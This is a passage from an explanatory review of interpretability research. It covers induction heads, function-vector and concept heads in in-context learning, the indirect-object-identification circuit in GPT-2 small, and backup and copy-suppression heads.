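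The idea is plausible because an induction head compares vectors. If earlier layers give an English word and its French translation similar vectors, the head will match them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves a related result for inexact matches between sequences of tokens. With very large attention weights, a two-layer induction circuit counts only exact repeats of the last few tokens. With smaller weights, it also uses shorter matches, much as older statistical language models did when they had too few examples of a long phrase.

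The final step is to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Every measurement that Olsson and colleagues could make on both gave much the same result, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same too. They also noted that large models often behave very differently from small ones, and urged caution when extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

### Confounds in the original study

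Olsson and colleagues discussed several ways in which they might be wrong. The most serious is that the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads would then form at the same time as many other mechanisms, and in large models, which have more heads, those other mechanisms might account for more of the in-context learning.

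The timing is also less precise for large models. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one, mostly taken at doubling intervals, so two events that happened at different times can easily seem simultaneous.

Finally, the score can stay flat while the mechanisms behind it change. The loss at token 50 keeps falling through training, and an improvement of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower loss, so keeping the difference constant may require new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their argument stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

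The score is also about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Few-shot performance, however, improves a great deal with size, so the score must be missing much of what people value in in-context learning.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

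Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured how ablating induction heads affects few-shot accuracy in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching and mean-ablated the top 1 or 3 per cent, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

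In one task the model sees strings of four letters. Those that repeat a pair, such as "X H X H", have the label "Foo", and random ones have the label "Bar". The labels mean nothing in themselves, so the model has to learn the rule from the examples. With ten examples, and 50 per cent accuracy expected by chance, the results were:

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
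| Remove 1% of heads, random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Remove 1% of heads, induction | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Block the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Remove 3% of heads, random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Remove 3% of heads, induction | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Block the induction pattern in those heads | 58.7% | 61.2% |

Crosbie and Shutova blocked the pattern by leaving each head in place but preventing it from attending to certain tokens. In this task, for example, the final colon could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. This did about as much damage as removing the heads, and more in InternLM2-20B when they blocked the pattern in 3 per cent of the heads. So the heads seem to matter because of where they attend.

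The effect extends to ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the 1 per cent of its heads with the highest induction scores cut the benefit of having ten examples by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for removing random heads. In a test of hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones. Crosbie and Shutova also pointed out that their experiments cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism.

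Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5 models a harder kind of repetition. For example, a sequence might contain blocks of the same three tokens in three fixed orders, a b c, b c a and c b a, strung together at random. Within the second block c is followed by a, and within the third by b. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed c will not predict well, because the next token also depends on the current block. Saanum and colleagues also built longer sequences in which the blocks form repeating groups.

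Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance-level predictions. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it could still do part of the task. Removing equal numbers of other heads had little effect on any of the three models.

Over the course of the sequence, some induction heads in the later layers learned to attend to the right block. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, head 14.3 relies on head 13.4, which attends to the previous token, to do this. Without head 13.4, head 14.3 still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but mostly in the wrong blocks. This supports the idea that induction heads in larger models can do more than match a single token. But the task consists entirely of repetition, so we would expect induction heads to do well on it.

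The same is true of serial recall, in which a model has to reproduce a list in order. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing heads with high induction scores harmed few-shot performance on this task more than removing random heads did.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a rival explanation for in-context learning. These heads produce an output, called a function vector, that represents the task in the prompt. For the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the task is something like "give the opposite". When researchers add the function vector to the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples, the model often performs the task.

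To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt might read "hot: small, big: cold, fast:". They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task:

score = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

A head scores highly if its usual output is enough to move the model back towards "slow".

They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vectors, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores are related. Function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores will therefore tend to remove some that also carry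 function vectors.

When Yin and Steinhardt ignored this overlap, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. They then repeated the test but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot, and the gap between the effects of removing each type widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two effects were about equal.

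The token-loss difference gave nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason for the conflict with earlier work.

One objection is that the exclusion test understates the role of induction. If a head is both an induction head and a function-vector head, sparing it also preserves whatever induction it performs. The test therefore shows that a model can manage without its purer induction heads, not that few-shot learning makes no use of induction. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment does not settle the matter either, since a function-vector head may also need to attend to the earlier labels. The tasks also differ, since the answer in Crosbie and Shutova's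 tests is one of a few labels already shown in the examples, so copying can produce it.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the comparison in October 2026 on three 3-billion-parameter models and found the same pattern. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. But how much a model relied on induction heads depended on how it got its depth. The model that had grown during training by duplicating its layers and the one that ran one block of layers twice both relied on them more than the standard model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for predicting later tokens.

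### Copying meanings

Part of the dispute is about what should count as induction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of head, the concept induction head, which copies whole words or names instead of single tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the word is about to appear for the second time. An ordinary induction head attends to the "w" in the first appearance and promotes that token, while a concept induction head attends to the end of the first appearance and copies information about the whole word.

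Feucht and colleagues identified these heads with activation patching. They started with a prompt in which a word had appeared earlier and took a head's output at the position just before the word was due to appear again. They inserted this output at the same position in a prompt in which the word had not appeared earlier. They then added the word's first token to that prompt and checked whether the patch raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that raises this probability must carry information about more than the next token.

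They then removed each type in turn from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the token-level heads, the models could no longer copy strings of random tokens but could still translate lists of words. Removing the concept heads left them able to copy random tokens but made them worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. The models could still copy ordinary English words after losing either type, because both types can copy them. The results for token-level heads were less clear in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b. When asked to copy a Python loop after losing 32 token-level heads, Llama-3-8B wrote an equivalent one-line expression.

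Concept heads seem to perform the "fuzzy" induction that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. But that team defined induction heads by a test on random tokens, and Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the best concept heads and the best induction heads. If concept heads count as induction heads, the original hypothesis is better supported, but the definition is looser. If they don't, other heads do much of the abstract copying in these models.

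Concept heads and function-vector heads also have different roles, at least in translation. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The separation is incomplete, since in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

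### Training with less reason to copy

All these ablations were done on fully trained models. Induction heads might still be necessary earlier in training, as a step towards a better mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt found some evidence for this in Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them later, but none of the eventual induction heads began as function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising long afterwards.

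Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether that early stage is necessary. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way and another with a loss that ignored every token an induction head could have predicted. These tokens, which completed a pair already seen in the same context, made up 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. The second model still read the repeated text but was not directly trained to predict it.

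By the end of training, the accuracy of the model trained without the reward for copying was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's at repeating random tokens. Scoring fewer tokens does not explain the gap. In a shorter control run, Şahin and colleagues left the same number of tokens out of scoring, but chose them at random. After 5,000 steps, that model repeated sequences about as well as the ordinary one (93.5 against 93.7 per cent), while the model trained without the reward for copying scored 13.3 per cent.

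They then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the prompt. The ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent and the modified one 19.5. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples whose answers differed from the right one, the ordinary model dropped to 15.1 per cent and the modified one scored 22.1. Copying had evidently helped the ordinary model when the examples contained the right answer and led it to wrong answers when they did not.

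The modified model also never went through the phase change. Its token-loss difference got worse during training while its few-shot ability grew. When Şahin and colleagues measured this difference only on tokens that induction cannot predict, the sudden jump disappeared in the ordinary model too. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw seems to come mostly from copying.

This is good evidence that a model can learn few-shot tasks without induction heads developing suddenly and strongly. It doesn't show that a model can learn them without any induction heads, because the modified model still formed some, though fewer and weaker. The accuracies are also low, and the main results come from one training run of each kind, although the trends were similar in a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters.

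*Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents its results as direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis, but they do not rule out a shared cause of induction heads and in-context learning. The paper retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters without the samples that contribute most to induction heads, or with extra copies of them. Removing up to 10 per cent of the samples delayed the heads, duplicating them brought the heads forward, and in-context learning moved in the same direction. But the paper measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference. The most influential samples were also highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX, so removing them could weaken anything else that a model learns from repetition.

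### What survives and what is disputed

The claim that induction heads exist in larger models and matter for copying has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores of 0.87 to 0.98 for the strongest head in each of eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Other components also contribute to copying. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, zeroing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16.

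The evidence since 2025 is mostly against the disputed claim that induction heads are responsible for most few-shot learning. Induction heads make a large difference when the answer is a label or sequence already in the prompt. For tasks that require a new answer, function-vector heads appear to matter more, and models can learn such tasks with much weaker induction. It is unclear how much induction contributes inside heads that perform both functions, and whether function-vector heads usually develop from induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, limits the causal claim to the attention-only model. It describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same principle of matching repeated sequences to retrieve tokens. The ablation experiments described here used models with at most about 20 billion parameters.

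## How GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence

In the indirect-object task, a model must finish a sentence that introduces two people and then names one of them again, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-2 small, which was not trained specifically for this task, arrives at "Mary".

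The test sentences came from 15 templates, filled in with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. The repeated name is the first of the two introduced in some sentences ("When John and Mary …, John") and the second in others. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable (e^3.56, taking geometric averages). The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of sentences, but the right name's average probability among all possible next tokens was only 49 per cent.

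Wang and colleagues traced this preference to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Each head matters at a particular position in the sentence, and the circuit contains 1.1 per cent of all possible head-position pairs.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | the name "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary" |
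| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | names, mostly when the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | which name to avoid |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | that "John" is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the same |
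| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |

### The heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues started at the output, applying path patching to each head's direct path to the logits at the final "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The logit difference fell sharply when they patched heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, and rose when they patched either of the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

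On average, the three helpful heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more each head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This suggested that the heads copy whatever name they attend to.

To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. This simulates a head that puts all its attention on that name. The copy score is how often the name's logit is among the five highest. All three heads scored above 95 per cent, while an average head scored less than 20 per cent. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name mover heads.

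A name mover would therefore copy "John" just as readily if it attended to that name, so the choice between the names depends on where it attends.

### The heads that steer the name movers

Attention depends on queries and keys. Wang and colleagues expected the keys to contain little task-specific information because the right name comes early in the sentence. GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so the key at "Mary" cannot reflect that "John" appears again later. The researchers therefore looked for heads that change the name movers' queries at the final "to".

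Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So these heads normally keep the name movers' attention away from the subject, which is why they are called "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject).

The S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention (0.51 on average) on the second "John". But the name movers also have to avoid the first "John", which the S-inhibition heads don't attend to directly. Information about the first "John" must therefore already be stored at the position of the second, where the S-inhibition heads can pick it up through V-composition and pass it to the name movers through Q-composition.

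### The heads that detect the repetition

Patching the routes into the S-inhibition heads' values led to four heads that act at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John". The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token after that, "went", as induction heads do.

An induction head normally relies on a previous-token head, so Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 at "went". They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend from "went" back to "John". This is the same K-composition Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. Wang and colleagues also looked for the Q-composition mechanism Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2, but found no significant effect through the induction heads' queries.

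The heads behave similarly outside these sentences. On sequences of 100 random tokens shown twice, 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest prefix-matching scores, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token.

In this circuit, however, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as information about "John", not to continue a sequence. At the second "John", an induction head would normally raise the score of "went", which would help predict neither the next word ("gave") nor the name at the end of the sentence. The same head can thus serve a different purpose depending on which later heads use its output. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode the information about "John", and they left out some checks for lack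 of time. For example, they did not examine the duplicate-token heads' weights to see whether those heads really match identical tokens.

Layer 5 contains another strong induction head, 5.1, that is not in the circuit. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that 5.1 and 5.5 specialise, which may explain why. When only one token matched, 5.5 had a prefix-matching score of about 0.7, while 5.1 scored below 0.3. Head 5.1 rose above 0.7 only when at least two tokens in a row matched. In the Mary and John sentences, the name repeats but the word before it does not, so 5.1 would have little to match.

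### Where "John" stood, and who "John" is

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways. They could pass on the repeated name itself, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it appears. Or they could pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared, called the position signal, so that the name movers avoid that position whatever name is there.

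In an ordinary sentence the two signals agree. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences, saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. The altered sentences kept, randomised or reversed the name, and kept or reversed the order. The table illustrates each alteration with "Mary and John …, John", using "Anna" and "Paul" as the random names. A positive logit difference still means that the model favours "Mary".

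| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Formula below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Paul …, Paul | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary …, Mary | original | reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary …, John | reversed | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Paul and Anna …, Paul | reversed | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
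| Mary and John …, Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The two effects roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The average error is about 7 per cent of the normal logit difference. The position signal is more than twice as strong as the token signal, and the model follows it when the two conflict. In the third row, the heads carry a token signal against "Mary", but the model still gives "Mary" the higher logit because the position signal points to the position of "John". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later built its reference model of the task from these two signals.

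The position signal is like what programmers call a pointer, a value that gives the location of some information instead of the information itself. The earlier heads indicate which of the two places to avoid, and the name movers then copy the name from the other one, so the earlier heads do not have to send the word "Mary" through the network. This also explains how the same heads can handle any pair of names.

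Wang and colleagues next tested where the S-inhibition heads get their signals. They replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences in which the position signal was different. The logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by changing the S-inhibition heads directly. When the replacement sentences had a different repeated name in the same place, the effect was less than 8 per cent of that drop. The induction and duplicate-token heads therefore supply nearly all of the position signal and very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may get the token signal more directly, since they attend to the second "John", where the name itself is available.

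It was still unclear what "position" meant. Wang and colleagues found that a longer opening, which moves both occurrences of "John" by the same amount, barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56). They expected the signal to encode mainly the distance between the two occurrences.

Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set. They found three features in layer 5 that noticeably affected the logit difference. These features seemed to encode whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

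To check this without relying on the autoencoder, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". The first test used outputs from prompts with different names and extra text both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Only the repeated name's place relative to "and" stayed the same. The model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs. In the second test, the replacement prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", and the model kept 43 per cent. The distance between the two occurrences therefore cannot carry most of the signal.

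An induction head could provide such a signal because it attends to the token after the first "John", which is "went" in "Mary and John went" but "and" in "John and Mary went". Its ordinary behaviour therefore distinguishes the two orders, though this is an inference from its attention pattern and doesn't explain every detail of the features.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) offers some evidence about how the name movers use the pointer. The features in their queries seemed to encode only position, while those in their keys encoded position or a combination of position and name. A query that encodes the position of "John" can interact with these keys to shift attention towards "Mary". The keys would then indicate where each name is without containing any information about which name repeats.

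### When both names repeat

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two people and the part where John gives something away. As a control, they added a sentence about John instead, so his name appeared three times and Mary's once.

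| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats "John" | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats "Mary" | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that adding just any sentence would not have caused the errors. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model uses repetition, but it is weaker evidence for the particular heads in the circuit. Wang and colleagues conceded that the examples are simple enough to find without knowing the circuit.

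The result also shows that the simple rule does not fully describe the model. The rule would discard both names, because both are repeated, and leave nothing to output, yet the model still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of these passages. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The name movers' queries therefore presumably carry signals against both names, but it is not known why the signal against "John" usually has the larger effect.

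### What the circuit leaves out

All 26 components are attention heads, because only attention can move information from one position to another. The MLP layers stay switched on in every experiment, so the circuit shows what the heads do with the help of the MLP layers. Removing just the first MLP layer makes the model favour "John" instead. Removing any one of the others has little effect, but removing all the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLP layers must therefore contribute something between them, but Wang and colleagues left identifying it to future work.

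The circuit also doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". No earlier head had a significant direct effect on the S-inhibition heads' queries, but three did help through their keys. Head 0.10 attends loosely to the first "John", and heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend loosely to "went". Wang and colleagues suggested that these three heads amplify the position signal and included them in the circuit as "fuzzy" members of their classes. But their attention patterns are hard to interpret. Head 5.8 gives "went" less than 0.1 of its attention, though only the first token in the text gets more.

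Some of what the circuit is missing shows up in the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran the same comparison of two names on 100,000 new prompts and found 884 errors. The published circuit reproduced only about 15 per cent of them. In the other cases it chose the right name, so something outside the circuit must have caused the full model's error.

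Zhang and colleagues searched for the missing parts by adding heads at particular positions. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75 per cent of the model's errors in a fresh test set, up from 14 per cent. It agreed with the model on correct answers almost as often as before. They then studied the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced.

Many of them involved the object being given. The added heads bring in information about the object, which changes how the S-inhibition heads read the second "John". When Zhang and colleagues inserted only this altered signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts. They also replaced the information about the object with what the model would have retrieved if the word had been "snack", which restored the right name in 107 cases. When they kept the S-inhibition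 heads from responding to this change, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object sometimes determines which name the model prefers, although the original account treats it as irrelevant.

The name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside, also help explain the error. Five heads in layer 0 change how the model represents the right name, which changes the key at that position. Inserting only the altered keys reproduced the error on 35 prompts. Setting the keys aside was reasonable when tracing the average behaviour, since the model is right more than 99 per cent of the time, but it leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

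### Why another study reports 79.7 per cent

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* that GPT-2 small solves the task only 79.7 per cent of the time. They describe this as within the range Wang and colleagues reported, but the two studies score the model differently.

Wang and colleagues count the model as correct if it gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", even if a third word scores higher than both. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write the next three tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and count it as correct only if the first token that isn't just a space or punctuation is exactly the right name.

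Suppose the right name is "Mary" and the model gives "the" a probability of 40 per cent, "Mary" 30 and "John" 1 (the numbers are invented). It passes the test of Wang and colleagues because "Mary" is more likely than "John", but fails Moghadasi and Ghaderi's because "the" is more likely than either. The 99.3 per cent measures how well the model chooses between the two names, while the 79.7 per cent also depends on whether it produces a name at all. The right name had an average probability of only 49 per cent in the original study, so we should expect some other word to beat it fairly often. The prompts also differ, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 300 of them, built from four templates, 29 names and eight objects.

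Most of the failures came from prompts in which John gave someone "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93.3 per cent), but on only 7.5 per cent of the other 255. The pattern held for prompts generated with different random seeds, with failure rates of 75 to 93.3 per cent for "the keys". The model may be predicting a phrase like "the keys to the car". The scoring would count this as a failure even if the circuit were working normally, because it does not distinguish a wrong name from a word that isn't a name.

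Moghadasi and Ghaderi mainly wanted to find out whether they could predict the model's failures from its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream entering layer 8, and compared the features on failed and successful prompts. The feature that differed most was on average about 56 times as active when the model failed. Its automatically generated label was "cryptographic keys". One possible but unproven explanation is that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys, and that this disrupts its choice of name.

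They tested this explanation in three ways, and the results did not support it:

- Removing the feature from the residual stream did not help. Accuracy on the 45 prompts about keys went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, which is one prompt fewer.
- A simple classifier predicted failure about as well from the raw residual stream as from the 100 features that differed most. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.929 and 0.927.
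- With five different random seeds, this feature came out on top only once.

The feature is a good indicator that the prompt mentions keys, but there is no evidence that it causes the failures. The ablation covered only one feature in one layer, so the cause could still be spread over several features or lie in an earlier layer. The errors that Zhang and colleagues traced show that an object can interfere with the S-inhibition heads. Testing whether "the keys" does so would require comparing the logits of the two names on these prompts.

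### How few heads can do the task

The number of heads in a circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last position determine the answer. The researchers took pairs of prompts with different right answers and replaced the outputs of a set of heads on one prompt with their outputs on the other. They tried all 16,384 combinations of GPT-2 small's 14 most influential heads. A set counted as sufficient if the swap made the model prefer the other prompt's answer in more than 90 per cent of 2,048 pairs. Such a set only has to carry the result at the end of the sentence, while the 26-head circuit also includes the heads that work out which name repeats, the backup heads and the negative heads. The smallest set can also differ between models that perform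 about equally well. Among ten training runs of another language model that differed only in their random seed, one run with 99 per cent accuracy on a task carried the answer in a single head, while another with 97 per cent accuracy needed five.

Another approach is to train a model only on this task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the sentences to sequences like "Mary John John", with one token before the names to mark the start and one after them to prompt the answer. With six names, there were 60 possible sequences. The models had no MLP layers or layer normalisation, and their residual stream had eight dimensions.

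With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. With two heads in the same layer, it got every sequence right. It had no more parameters than before, because each head was half as wide.

Adhikari compared the heads' outputs at the last position with combinations of the two names. One head attends to the first two names and writes roughly their sum. The other head writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name:

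(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 · Mary

The cancellation is only approximate, since the second head's output also has a component in the direction of the sum.

GPT-2 small searches for the repeated name, but this model does not need to, since the third name is always the repeated one. It can promote the first two names and subtract the third. Because the model has only one layer, the query at the last position is the same for every sequence, and the heads cannot directly compare names. Two of Adhikari's tests fit this explanation. When all the names had the same embedding, the second head attended mostly to the third position. When Adhikari trained the model without position information, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent.

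In a July 2026 conference paper, Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models also have to do many other things. The small model's results are consistent with this but don't test it, because its task is also much easier. GPT-2 small handles varied sentences and a hundred different names. The small model sees all 60 sequences in every training batch, so its perfect score shows that two heads can represent the solution, but not that they would work on new sequences. Adhikari acknowledges that the experiment does not show how well the two-head circuit would work on longer or more varied sentences.

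A version with two layers and one head in each is closer to GPT-2 small. In the first layer, the third position attends more to the name it does not repeat, and the second layer's head then reads mainly from the third position. Adhikari removed the first layer's output from each input of the second head in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent for the query, 93 per cent for the value and 27 per cent for the key. This model therefore depends mostly on Q- and V-composition, the same two forms that connect the S-inhibition heads to the rest of the circuit in GPT-2 small.

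## Backup heads, negative heads and self-repair

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured by logit difference, fell by only 5 per cent, much less than we would expect given what these heads do.

They ran this test to check whether they had missed any name movers. With the three heads ablated, they used path patching again to measure every other head's direct effect on the logits, and found that many of these effects had changed. Heads that had helped slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative heads, which normally lower the score of "Mary", lowered it less, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

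Three terms describe what can happen when a head is missing:

- *Redundancy* means that several parts do the same job all the time. If two heads each add 1 to the logit difference, removing one lowers it by 1 and leaves the other's contribution unchanged. The model may still choose the right name, because the remaining head is enough.
- *Backup* means that a head takes over the role of a missing one. Its own output changes in response to the ablation.
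- *Self-repair* is any change in later parts of the model that offsets an ablation. Backup is one form of it. Another is a negative head that subtracts less than before.

### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues gave the name "backup name movers" to eight heads that had a direct effect of more than 2 per cent after the ablation and did not already belong to another class. They call the choice arbitrary, and note that a different selection would hardly change how the circuit performs. In the intact model, the eight behave in quite different ways:

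| Heads | Attend mainly to | Write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary", like the name movers | "Mary" |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | both names |
| 11.2 | the first "John" | mostly "John" |
| 9.7 | the second "John" | unclear |

The last entry is unclear because Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 as copying "John" in one place and as writing negatively in another. They did not investigate why heads that behave so differently all support "Mary".

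Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be backup heads in the strict sense. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it, so these two produce the same output whether or not the name movers are ablated. Only the final layer normalisation can change their effect on the logits. Their contribution after the ablation is therefore mostly redundancy. The four backup heads in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not to the loss of 10.0, and the two in layer 11 can respond to all three.

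### Copy suppression

The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, look like name movers with the sign reversed. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of these heads' OV matrices and repeated the copying test, the heads scored 98 per cent, against 12 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model avoid overconfident predictions, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training.

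A year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They found a general behaviour with three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

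In most text, a word that has just appeared is often a poor guess for the next one, so suppressing it tends to help. In the sentence about Mary and John, the predicted word has also appeared before, but it is the right answer, so suppressing it looks like an error.

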